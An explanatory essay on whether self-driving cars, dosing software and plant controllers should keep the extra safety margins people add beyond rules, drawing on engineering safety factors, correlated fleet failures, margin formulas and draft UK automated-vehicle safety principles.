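# Should AI systems keep the safety margins that people add beyond the rules?

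## What people add beyond the rules, and why

A safety margin is the distance people keep between what they do and the point where it would cause harm. Rules set part of that distance, and people often add more. As software takes over driving, prescribing and plant control, its designers have to decide whether it should keep the extra margin.

On a motorway in the rain, drivers commonly drop back until the car ahead is more than two seconds away, though no law requires it. *Analysis of Car-Following Behaviors under Different Conditions on the Entrance Section* found that drivers near the entrance of one Shanghai road tunnel left longer gaps on average in rain than in fair weather, in both free-flowing and jammed traffic.

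A doctor prescribes the blood thinner apixaban to an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. According to *Appropriateness of DOAC Prescribing Before and During Hospital Admission*, the label allows a reduced dose only if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: being at least 80 years old, weighing at most 60 kg, and having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. This patient meets only the age criterion, but the doctor prescribes the reduced dose anyway.

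And in a chemical plant, an operator who may run a unit at up to 400 °C holds it at 380.

### One scale for all of them

The *rule minimum* is the least caution that a law, label, standard or procedure requires. The *hard limit* is the point where harm or failure begins, which may lie beyond the rule minimum. The *discretionary margin* is the extra caution a person adds beyond the rule minimum by choice or habit.

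The cases can be compared on a scale where the hard limit is 0 and the rule minimum is 1. If *h* is the hard limit, *r* the rule minimum and *c* the value the person chooses, the person's position on the scale is (*c* − *h*)/(*r* − *h*). Anything above 1 is discretionary margin, while a value between 0 and 1 breaks the rule without yet doing harm.

For the driver, the quantity is time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed, in seconds. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that German drivers risk a fine below 0.9 seconds, although the official recommendation is 1.8. The hard limits and plant temperatures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

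| | Driver | Doctor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | time headway | dose, as a share of the labelled dose | temperature of the unit |
| Hard limit (0) | 0.5 s | 200% | 440 °C |
| Rule minimum (1) | 0.9 s | 100% | 400 °C |
| Value chosen | 2.1 s | 50% | 380 °C |
| Position on the scale | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In real cases, a hard limit can move, and there can be more than one. Rain shifts the driver's hard limit but not the legal figure, so a driver who keeps the same headway in a downpour has less margin. The doctor's scale has a second hard limit at the other end, because too little of the drug leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, so moving the dose further from one harm brings it closer to the other.

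Nuclear engineers routinely draw such scales. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide SSG-70 gives one for the temperature of a reactor's coolant. It rises from the range of steady operation to an alarm setting, an operational limit, a setting that triggers the safety system automatically, and the safety limit, beyond which the fuel might release significant amounts of radioactivity. According to the guide, the gaps between these marks allow for routine fluctuations, a slow response from the operator, and the delay before the safety system takes effect.

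Even there, the regulator's limit can be some way below the point of failure. IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) gives the example of the metal cladding around the fuel, which has a maximum allowed temperature of 1200 °C. A plant whose calculated temperature reaches that limit has no margin left under the rule. But its fuel rods may still have a shape that water can cool, and the real safety limit is the loss of that shape.

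### What the extra is for

Part of a discretionary margin covers the person's *own error*, the uncertainty that comes from their perception, judgement and control. In *Time headway in car following and operational performance during unexpected braking*, Van Winsum assessed braking skill and preferred headway separately in 16 experienced drivers, and found that those who braked less efficiently preferred to stay further back. Own error may be systematic (a driver who brakes late every time) or random (one who brakes late on some days and early on others). Drivers can correct directly for a systematic error they know about, but they have little choice but to leave extra room for a random one.

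*Outside variation* is the uncertainty that comes from the world and other people, however skilled the actor is. Snow is a clear example. The friction coefficient μ between tyre and road can drop from 0.7–0.8 to 0.1–0.3, as *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions* reports. A car's braking distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity, so at 80 km/h it needs about 34 metres when μ is 0.75 and about 126 metres when μ is 0.2. No skill at the wheel shortens that. (The car ahead usually slides on the same snow, so the gap need not grow by the full difference.)

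Other people's mistakes are, strictly speaking, part of outside variation, but they should be treated separately because people, unlike snow, may change their behaviour in response to the margin. The reactor scale leaves room for these mistakes. Its designers set the safety system to start early enough to keep the temperature below the safety limit even if an operator makes an error.

A margin may also lean away from the worse of two unequal harms. Many doctors who prescribe too little of a blood thinner fear bleeding, particularly in elderly patients, according to *The Importance of Appropriate Dosing of Nonvitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants*. The same article holds that they have the ranking the wrong way round, since strokes disable people and most bleeds are manageable. The reasoning is sound in form even where the ranking is wrong, and there is a standard calculation for it. Suppose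 each unit of caution too many costs *a* and each unit too few costs *b*. Expected cost is then lowest at the margin *m* for which

P(caution needed > *m*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If too little caution does nineteen times as much harm as too much, the right margin will be too small one time in twenty. Someone who knew exactly how much caution was needed would add no margin, however unequal the harms. When people are unsure, the more harmful it is to fall short than to overdo it, the larger the margin should be.

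The calculation needs a probability distribution, and often nobody has one. Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors, such as building a bridge to hold twice its heaviest expected load, are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

Finally, people keep margins to avoid blame or discomfort. Emerson's *Making Advanced Process Control Practical* (2013) says plant operators like to stay in a comfort zone away from the limits, though Emerson sells control systems and so has an interest in getting operators to run closer to them. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* describes the temptation to clamp a plant's variables inside tight limits, which leaves the automatic controller no room to adjust them. This makes the shift quieter but may not make the plant any safer.

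A single observed gap can serve several of these purposes at once. Headways can grow from 1.5–2.0 seconds on a dry road to 2.5–4.0 seconds in snow, and the same article on snowy weather cites simulator experiments in which drivers reacted 0.3 to 0.8 seconds more slowly. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the headway grows by about 1.5 seconds, and slower reactions could account for a fifth to a half of that. The rest might allow for the slippery road, other drivers, or the driver's own nerves. The reasons for the doctor's half dose are just as hard to separate, and could include doubt about a patient close to the cut-offs, fear of a bleed, and a wish not to be the one who caused it.

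### How a machine comes by a margin

The most direct way is for engineers to write a limit into the system. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019) added an engineered safety state to a controller that had learned from recorded drivers, because learning alone did not guarantee safety. The addition may have made the car follow others less like a person would, and the paper advises against one version whose very large desired distance led to traffic jams. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) used constraints on lane position and on time to collision, the time left before two vehicles meet if neither changes speed. A network that only copied drivers drifted out of its lane after a few seconds. The constrained network kept to its lane but still broke the constraints in some tests. A written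 limit doesn't specify how much distance the machine should keep from that limit, so a controller that benefits from speed will tend to operate right beside it.

A machine can also acquire a margin by training on human approval or on a reward. It acts, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. When people give the score, a passenger who dislikes being close to a lorry will mark the machine down whether or not the distance was dangerous. When a formula gives it, someone has to choose the numbers. Zhu and colleagues used

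*r* = *F*<sub>TTC</sub> + *F*<sub>headway</sub> − *F*<sub>jerk</sub>,

in which the first term punishes a short time to collision and the last punishes jolts. For the headway term they fitted a lognormal curve to 1,341 recorded stretches of car-following, and the machine earned most where the curve was highest, near 1.3 seconds. The recordings came from 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on a Californian freeway in April 2005. Whatever led those commuters to keep that distance in a building traffic jam, the figure went into the reward.

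A number in a formula is easy to find and change. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) took a headway value from earlier work, lowered it to outperform human drivers, and added a separate reward for the safety of the car behind. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) based its reward on the gap that drivers prefer, partly because a smaller gap can make passengers uncomfortable. In such designs, some of the gap's purposes have their own terms in the formula, so an engineer can change one without changing the others.

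Imitation learning offers no such control. The model learns to reproduce what an expert did next in recorded demonstrations. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) calls this the standard approach for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a path. Tesla's *Article 39* says the network at the core of its FSD (Supervised) system learns to imitate high-quality, safe human driving.

*ARC* (2021) trained a network to copy a simulator's default driver, a program that aims for a headway of two seconds. At each moment, the network received three numbers: its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the headway. Training reduced the difference between the network's actions and the program's. The network was never given the reason for choosing two seconds, so it would have learned the same thing if the reason had been bad brakes.

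A recording of a driver's headway doesn't show how much of it covers reaction time and how much is reserve, and this matters when a machine's reaction time differs from the driver's. One driver might take 1.5 seconds to react and want 0.5 seconds in reserve, while another takes 0.7 seconds and wants 1.3. Both keep a two-second headway, so their recordings look identical. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds would need a headway of 0.7 seconds to keep the first driver's reserve and 1.5 seconds to keep the second's.

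More recordings would not settle which driver it was. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behaviour as π = *p*(*R*), where *R* is what the person wants and *p* is a planner containing all their skill and bias. For any behaviour and any *R*, some *p* makes the two fit. Preferring the simplest pair of *p* and *R* does not help, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest, and a pair in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards is about as simple as the sensible one. Choosing between pairs requires an assumption from outside the recordings. Van Winsum's separate test of braking skill helps tell the two drivers apart only if we also assume that people do not brake badly on purpose.

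Developers know about the problem, and some try to attach the missing reasons. Because the same motion can have different causes, *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses other models to infer the most likely one from the scene. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) pairs each recorded driving decision with the factors that motivated it. So far, the stated reasons have only a weak effect on the driving. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four driving models gave before choosing a path. Even in the most responsive model, Alpamayo-1.5, changing the decision in the text moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. When that model's own text announced a move to the left or right, the path went that way in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Another model,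 AutoVLA, took a path that matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings, yet deleting the text affected its path more than changing what the text said. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no correlation across 13 models between answering questions about causes correctly and predicting paths accurately. Neither group tested following distance, so reasons for keeping a particular distance might fare better, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

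In medicine, the written record often leaves out the reason for a safety margin. *Initial rivaroxaban dosing in patients with atrial fibrillation* found that doctors' letters regularly gave no justification for an inadequately reduced dose of rivaroxaban, another blood thinner. A system that learned from those letters would often see the dose but not the reason for it.

An AI system that learns from people may not learn caution. Drivers are advised to stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, according to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, but many keep less. Zhu and colleagues' machine got its best score for a gap of 1.3 seconds, which is also less than advised. In one experiment, drivers followed 19% to 33% more closely in fog than in sunshine, although more room would seem wise, according to *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation*. *Clinical impact of inappropriate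 DOAC dosing in atrial fibrillation* found that 27.4% of patients were on the wrong dose of blood thinner, and about a quarter of those doses were too high.

In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) want cars to drive like people because drivers know unwritten norms that no traffic law can fully capture, but they also note that people run red lights. A car that copies human drivers will learn both the norms and the violations unless someone separates them. Tesla allegedly told some of the staff who label its training videos to ignore signs against U-turns and against turning right on red, so that the car would drive more like a human. This claim appears in InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, which cites a Business Insider report based on accounts from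 17 current and former employees. Developers can also program a car to break a rule directly. A recall notice from NHTSA (2022), the American road-safety regulator, covers up to 53,822 Teslas whose software had a "rolling stop" function that could take them through an all-way stop without stopping.

Few authors ask in general what a more capable machine should do with the safety margin people leave. Most of the debate takes place within single fields, such as traffic engineering, medicine or plant design, and it points to three answers. The first is to keep the human margin, because nobody can say for certain which parts of it the machine could do without. The second is to recalculate the margin from the machine's own error and the outside variation it faces, regardless of how much people left. The third is to start with the human margin and reduce it only as evidence accumulates that a smaller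 one is safe.

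## The case for keeping human margins

Four independent arguments support keeping the human margin. Philosophers of engineering have worked out one in detail, which concerns dangers that can't be assigned a probability. The others draw on debates about building codes, traffic law and driverless cars.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advised letting nobody remove the fence until they could explain why someone had put it there. The principle is now called Chesterton's fence.

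A safety margin can be such a fence. When people adjust a margin over many years in response to accidents and near misses, it can reach a sensible value even if nobody records the reasons. Anyone who shrinks it without knowing those reasons can't tell which protection they are removing, so they should leave it alone until they find out.

According to Galambos, a structural engineer, engineers' safety factors evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, compare the process to someone walking blindfolded in search of the highest point in a hilly landscape, who feels the slope, takes a step and forgets the steps before. The walker may well end up somewhere high but could not justify the route. Similarly, they write, there may be good reasons behind a long-established factor, although the details are sometimes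 lost.

Some margins have recorded reasons. To work out a safe human dose from an animal study, toxicologists start with a dose that did the animals no harm. They commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. When they get better data on one of these differences, they can change that factor alone. A driver's two-second margin is a single number, with no record of how much of it is there for each reason.

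Chesterton's principle is harder to apply to habits, because people learn from accidents only if they notice them and can trace them to the margin. Engineers notice and investigate a collapsed bridge. But a driver can follow too closely for thirty years and never crash. A doctor whose patient bleeds will suspect the blood thinner, but if a patient on half the dose has a stroke, the doctor can't tell whether the full dose would have prevented it. Habits formed from such uneven feedback may reflect a systematic error rather than a good reason.

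Even an established safety factor can be too small. Clausen and Cantwell describe a hypothetical substance that blinds rats but has no observed effect at 4 mg per kilogram. Dividing by the usual factor of 10 gives a safe limit for people of 0.4 mg per kilogram. A statistical analysis of the same hypothetical data estimates that the highest harmless dose for people is between about 0.15 and 33 mg per kilogram, so 0.4 mg might not be safe.

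The reason for keeping a longer following distance is partly known. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that a three-second rule is better than a two-second one because people's reaction times vary so widely. A designer whose car always reacts in 0.2 seconds could claim to know why the extra margin exists and that the car doesn't need it.

That designer knows one reason, but there may be several. In the earlier example of driving in snow, slower reactions could explain at most about half of the extra gap. Chesterton's principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change a habit, whether or not the habit is right. Clausen and Cantwell ask how good the statistics must be before they should override a factor that evolved, and admit that they have no answer. A reasonable rule of thumb is to weigh a habit by how much people could have learned from its history. By that rule, a bridge builder's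 factor deserves a good deal of weight, a driver's gap less, and the half dose very little.

### Rules that count on slack

Lawmakers who set a minimum safety margin don't usually expect everyone to do exactly the minimum. How much safety the rule produces depends on what people do, and most leave a larger margin than it requires. Machines that aim for the minimum follow the rule but change how much safety it produces.

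Germany fines drivers for headways below 0.9 seconds. In a hypothetical example, 5% of drivers keep a headway between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, and everyone else stays further back. In a certain kind of sudden stop, any car with a headway below 1.2 seconds crashes, so 5% of drivers would crash. If self-driving cars that hold exactly 0.9 seconds and react no faster than people replaced all the drivers, every car would crash in such a stop, even though the law hadn't changed.

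This general argument has no obvious author, but the British government has come close to stating its main premise. In its *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* (June 2025), the Department for Transport said that a careful driver pays attention, obeys the traffic rules, and drives in a cautious style that suits the conditions. The last item would be unnecessary if obeying the rules were cautious enough. Lundgren (2020) likewise argues in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* that nobody can judge a machine's decisions without considering the traffic system around it. He gives the example of roundabouts, which tend to have more accidents than ordinary junctions but far fewer serious ones.

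Dosing could work the same way. If regulators expected doctors to use their discretion with patients who narrowly miss the criteria for a reduced dose, a program that applied the criteria exactly would give some of those patients more of the drug than the regulators intended. Regulators may or may not expect this, and for blood thinners it is doubtful that they should, given the evidence that doctors often underdose.

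Some rules already require enough safety without an added margin. According to a textbook by Ditlevsen and Madsen, cited by Clausen and Cantwell, a structure built to the code's design values is just sufficiently safe, so a builder who adds more strength is doing more than anyone can reasonably ask. If a traffic rule doesn't make driving sufficiently safe, the obvious remedy is to fix the rule. Keeping it and programming cars with the human habits that made up for it seems roundabout. And a car that reacts faster than a person may be able to stop in time at 0.9 seconds.

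A gap of 0.9 seconds may be enough for a machine, but the legal minimum was chosen for people, so its legality is no evidence of that. Changing the rule is also difficult while people and machines share the road. Raising the minimum to the recommended 1.8 seconds for everyone would make offenders of many ordinary drivers, so lawmakers would need a separate standard for machines. Until they have one, a machine that aims for 0.9 seconds is relying on a limit meant for people. Other road users may also count on the extra room that people leave, which would make its loss more serious.

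### Dangers without a probability

Decision theorists distinguish between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, while an explorer in an unmapped jungle faces uncertainty, including animals that nobody has described. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) warns of a "tuxedo syndrome" among risk analysts, who treat decisions about technology as if the probabilities were known, as in a casino, when the analysts actually face the explorer's kind of uncertainty.

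The argument for keeping human margins then runs as follows:

1. Some of the dangers a machine will meet have no meaningful probability, and nobody has thought of some of them at all.
2. A calculated margin allows only for the dangers that someone put into the calculation.
3. Plain extra distance from the hard limit helps against many dangers, whether or not anyone foresaw them.
4. So replacing a generous human margin with a smaller calculated one gives up protection that does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

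*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the standard list of what engineers' safety factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can often describe the variation in loads and materials. The rest are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

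Statistical estimates can be unreliable even for loads and materials, because data are scarcest for the extreme cases that matter most. For example, measurements might show that drivers need a gap of 1 second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two common bell-like curves, the gamma and the lognormal, can both fit these figures. On either curve, the gap needed exceeds 1.3 seconds about 15% of the time. But it exceeds 2.5 seconds about once in 9,000 cases on the gamma curve and once in 1,800 on the lognormal. The estimated danger therefore differs fivefold depending on which curve an engineer chooses, and ordinary amounts of data are not enough to determine which is right.

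In Hansson's best-known illustration, a builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts work out that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should put in the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, everyone on board could drown.

Some engineers don't accept this way of thinking. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a safety factor is itself a statistical quantity, that no single value of it means much, and that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Ditlevsen (1997), in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, said a standard probabilistic code was urgently needed. But he found that two such codes could be about equally justifiable and still imply costs of failure that differ by several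 orders of magnitude, and he proposed a principle of prudence for choosing between them. That choice brings back some of the judgement that the probabilities were supposed to replace.

Doorn and Hansson conclude that safety factors and probabilistic analysis complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for deciding which dangers to deal with first and for estimating how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications it can't give an objective probability of failure. In *From the casino to the jungle* (2009), Hansson ranks safety factors and multiple barriers above probabilistic analysis for handling uncertainty. None of this work is about the habits of drivers or doctors. Engineers choose their safety factors deliberately and publish them, so extending the argument to discretionary margins needs further justification.

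The problem with that step is that no one can measure unknown dangers, so they could justify a gap of four or ten seconds as easily as one of two. The extra caution might also have unknown dangers of its own. Hansson concedes that almost any decision could lead to some unforeseen disaster and that people have to ignore most of these possibilities. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Had scientists heeded it, they would have stopped the experiments that soon showed polywater does not exist.

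Hansson proposes some informal criteria for separating serious cases from fanciful ones. One is whether much more of the uncertainty attaches to one option than to the other. Another is novelty, since unknown dangers come mainly from untested things. A car with new software that follows at 0.7 seconds meets both criteria fairly well, because most surprises on a motorway are worse with less room to brake, and nobody has long experience of such cars in large numbers. The half dose of apixaban does badly on the first, because the dose has a hard limit on either side. The argument therefore gives some support to the driver's margin and hardly any to the doctor's, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. The most that can be said for two seconds in particular is that people have tried it for a long time, which isn't true of a newly calculated figure.

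### Ten thousand copies of one mistake

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but if 10,000 cars run the same software, they all share its flaws. Someone can therefore accept that a machine errs no more often than a person and still want it to keep a bigger margin than its average error would justify.

Suppose each of 10,000 human drivers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any given day, independently of the others. Now suppose they are replaced by 10,000 copies of one system that drives perfectly except for a single flaw. Some rare condition triggers the flaw on one day in 10,000, and every car crashes that day. With *n* cars and a daily crash chance of *p* for each, the average number of crashes per day is *np* in both cases. The variance, which measures how far single days stray from the average, is *n* times as large for the copies: *n*²*p*(1 − *p*), compared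 with *np*(1 − *p*) for the people.

| | 10,000 human drivers | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car crashes on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average crashes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 100 |
| Worst day in 10,000 days (27 years) | probably 6 or 7 crashes | 10,000 crashes, or none if the trigger never comes |

The copies' safety record would also be misleading. After 1,000 days, the human drivers would have had about 1,000 crashes, and there is a 90% chance that the copies would have had none. A regulator comparing the two would conclude that the copies were much safer.

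Real fleets fall somewhere in between, and so do human drivers, because they can all meet the same black ice on the same morning. If the correlation between any two cars is *ρ*, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 101 times as large as it would be for independent drivers.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a botched software update, a power cut that puts out the traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could invalidate safety forecasts that treat crashes as independent events. In 2026, the Department for Transport reported a similar worry in its summary of replies to its call for evidence: automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

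A margin can make a small shared flaw harmless, though it doesn't make shared flaws rarer. Suppose a certain kind of glare makes every car in a fleet overestimate its headway by 0.4 seconds, and the hard minimum is 0.5 seconds. If the cars aim for 0.7 seconds, their actual headway is 0.3, and the whole fleet is below the minimum. With a target of 2 seconds, they still have 1.6, and their owners may never notice the flaw.

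One objection is that a margin is a crude remedy. It is useless if the cars fail to detect a stopped lorry at all. Developers have more precise tools, such as sending an update to a few cars first. Copies also share corrections, so what developers learn from one crash can improve every car, as the Department for Transport and Koopman and Widen both point out. If average harm is the same, it also isn't obvious why anyone should mind whether it is spread out or concentrated on a few days.

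Sending an update to a few cars first catches flaws that show up quickly. It is much less likely to catch a flaw that is triggered only years later, and then the last crash may happen before anyone can learn from the first. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The average is one expected death in both cases, but he holds that there can be moral reasons to take one more seriously than the other. In practice, the average harm would not stay equal either. A city's ambulances can deal with seven crashes in a day but not with 10,000, so more of the injured would die if the crashes happened together.

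This argument is stronger when a system has many copies and a single event can affect them all. It applies to a car fleet, or to a dosing program that hundreds of hospitals use, but much less to a controller tuned for a single plant.

### The careful human in British law

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

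"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, as the department notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Under the Act, someone who has just taken over from a self-driving car can be liable if their conduct falls below what could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. For the vehicle, the Act refers to a level of safety, which sounds like a test of results rather than conduct.

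On that reading, the law requires a car to be at least as safe as a human driver, but not to keep the same margins. A car that reacts faster than a person could keep the human gap and be safer, or shorten the gap until it was only as safe as the person. Both would meet the standard. In its call for evidence, the department also leaned towards this view, accepting that machines may act differently from people so long as road safety is no worse overall.

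In its draft principles of June 2026, set out in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department instead proposes to set the standard equal to that of careful and competent drivers, not higher, and to test it through the vehicle's behaviour. It decided against a numerical target for crashes because British trials are too small to give statistically significant results for some years, and collision figures would arrive too late for the decision to let a vehicle onto the road. Deaths are rarer still, at about one per 192 million miles in the UK by Koopman and Widen's figures.

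One of the ten draft principles is that vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins". It doesn't specify how large these margins should be or require them to match the ones people leave. Under another principle, any human driving data that developers use should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, which would rule out copying the average motorist's habits, such as tailgating.

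So neither the Act nor the draft requires a human margin as such, but a test of behaviour may still favour one in practice. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have based their framework for automated vehicles on the one driving examiners use. Their Dutch counterpart is considering comparing automated vehicles with drivers good enough to start training as examiners. An examiner who would fail a learner for following 0.7 seconds behind another vehicle will want a good reason to pass an automated vehicle that does the same.

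Koopman and Widen would welcome a test of conduct, because they don't think good overall safety figures are enough. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but in which every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. The public might well reject that fleet, and a court could find a human driver negligent for doing the same thing. Some of those who replied to the government disagreed, saying assessors should look at outcomes because machines can't be expected to replicate human driving.

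A test of behaviour can miss a flaw that every vehicle shares. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. But 10,000 copies with the same flaw could all pass the test and then all fail on the same day. To allow for this kind of uncertainty, some people the department consulted before the call for evidence suggested applying a safety factor to the human baseline, for example by requiring machines to match the safest few per cent of drivers, but the draft does not include one.

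The principles are not yet in force. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 9 September 2026 and that the government planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. Under the Act, the statement takes effect only if both Houses approve it. A draft United Nations regulation also uses a careful human as its general standard and could come into force in early 2027.

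## The case for recalculating margins from the machine's own error

If only results count, designers have no special reason to keep a margin that people sized for their own eyes and reflexes, which a machine doesn't have. On this view, they should calculate a new margin from the machine's own error, the variation in its surroundings and how bad a failure would be.

Control engineers already calculate safety margins from the error in the machine's own model. A controller runs a chemical process using a model that is never quite right, so it has to stay some distance (the back-off) from the limits. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Bradford, Imsland and colleagues, 2021) calculates that distance for a bioreactor. It simulates many versions of the process, all consistent with the data, and tightens the controller's limits until enough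 of the simulated runs stay within the real limits. The calculation does not depend on how a human operator would have run the reactor. According to the paper, a controller that ignores the gaps in its model risks breaking a limit, but it can run closer to the limits if its model keeps learning.

Advocates of probabilistic design have a related complaint about fixed safety factors. According to *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021), these factors typically make designs too conservative, and badly chosen ones can make them unreliable. None of this work covers margins that machines copy from people, but the complaint seems to apply even more strongly to them, since engineers at least choose a safety factor on purpose.

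### The formula

In *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024), the distance from a limit is a multiple of the spread of the prediction error. Adding a term for bias, and splitting the spread according to where it comes from, gives a general formula:

margin = bias + *z* × √(own error² + outside variation²).

The margin is the distance to keep from the hard limit. Bias is how much closer to the limit the actor ends up, on average, than they meant to. Own error is the standard deviation of the actor's random error, and outside variation is the standard deviation of what the world and other people do. All four have the same unit, such as seconds or degrees. The number *z* comes from the bell curve and depends on how often the actor may cross the limit. It is 1.64 for 1 time in 20, 2.33 for 1 in 100, and 3.09 for 1 in 1,000.

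The formula holds if the machine's own error and outside variation are independent and both follow a bell curve. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the formula adds their squares rather than the errors themselves. The safe-distance formula for cars and the planning margins in radiotherapy are based on similar reasoning.

Suppose a person whose errors have no bias accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the limit. If their own error is 0.5 and the outside variation is 0.4, they need a margin of 3.09 × √(0.25 + 0.16) = 1.98. With the same outside variation and accepted risk, a machine whose own error is 0.1 needs a margin of 3.09 × √(0.01 + 0.16) = 1.27. Its own error is 80% smaller, but its margin is only about 36% smaller. Even a machine with no error of its own would need a margin of 1.24, because the outside variation would remain.

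Part of this margin may already be in the rules. If the rule minimum in the example were a distance of 1 from the hard limit, the person would add 0.98 beyond that minimum and the machine would add 0.27, which is 72% less.

Bias adds its full amount to the margin because it is outside the square root. If the machine also ended up 0.7 too close to the limit every time, it would need a margin of 1.97 and lose almost all its advantage.

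### How much risk to accept

The 1 in 1,000 was an arbitrary choice. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) gives the standard rule for a better one: pick the design for which its own cost, plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, is lowest. Suppose each unit of margin costs 1, and each crossing of the limit costs *C*, however far it goes. More margin is worth having as long as the crossings it prevents would cost more than the margin does. The two balance when

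φ(*z*) = *s*/*C*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and *s* is the total spread (the square root in the margin formula). With the same two actors as before, the best choices are:

| Cost of one crossing | Person (own error 0.5) | Machine (own error 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | margin 1.42, risk 1 in 76 | margin 0.99, risk 1 in 126 |
| 190 | margin 1.98, risk 1 in 1,000 | margin 1.33, risk 1 in 1,600 |
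| 1,900 | margin 2.41, risk 1 in 12,000 | margin 1.60, risk 1 in 19,000 |

When failure becomes ten times as costly, the acceptable risk falls by slightly more than a factor of ten, but the margin grows by only 0.3 to 0.6. At the same costs, the machine should also run less risk than the person, because each unit of margin adds more safety for the machine. In the middle row, its best margin is 1.33 rather than 1.27, a cut of 33% instead of 36%.

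Structural engineers set their targets on the same principle. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), uses an index β that plays the role of *z*. The target rises from 3.1 (about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per year) where safety is expensive and a collapse would do little harm, to 4.7 (about 1 in a million) where safety is cheap and a collapse would be grave. The committee also advises a higher target when loads and strengths vary little, because the extra safety then takes very little effort. JCSS (2025) lists the same targets as current in its own code and in the international standard ISO 2394.

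The committee acknowledges that the method has limits. Where lives are at stake, finding the best level usually means putting a price on them, which is controversial. The targets also don't cover failures from human error or ignorance, so a building that meets its target may still be more likely to fall down than calculated.

### When caution does harm

Too large a safety margin can do harm, and in medicine that harm can include deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants a trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of getting an ineffective drug approved. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting a good one, using American data on the burden of each disease. The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver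 and 1.2% for prostate cancer. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced form of pancreatic cancer survive five years, so they have much less to lose from a drug that fails than from never getting one that works.

So one standard margin was far too cautious for some diseases and not cautious enough for another. The exact figures depend on how heavily one weighs side effects against the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a dying patient and a drug company's shareholders would weigh them differently.

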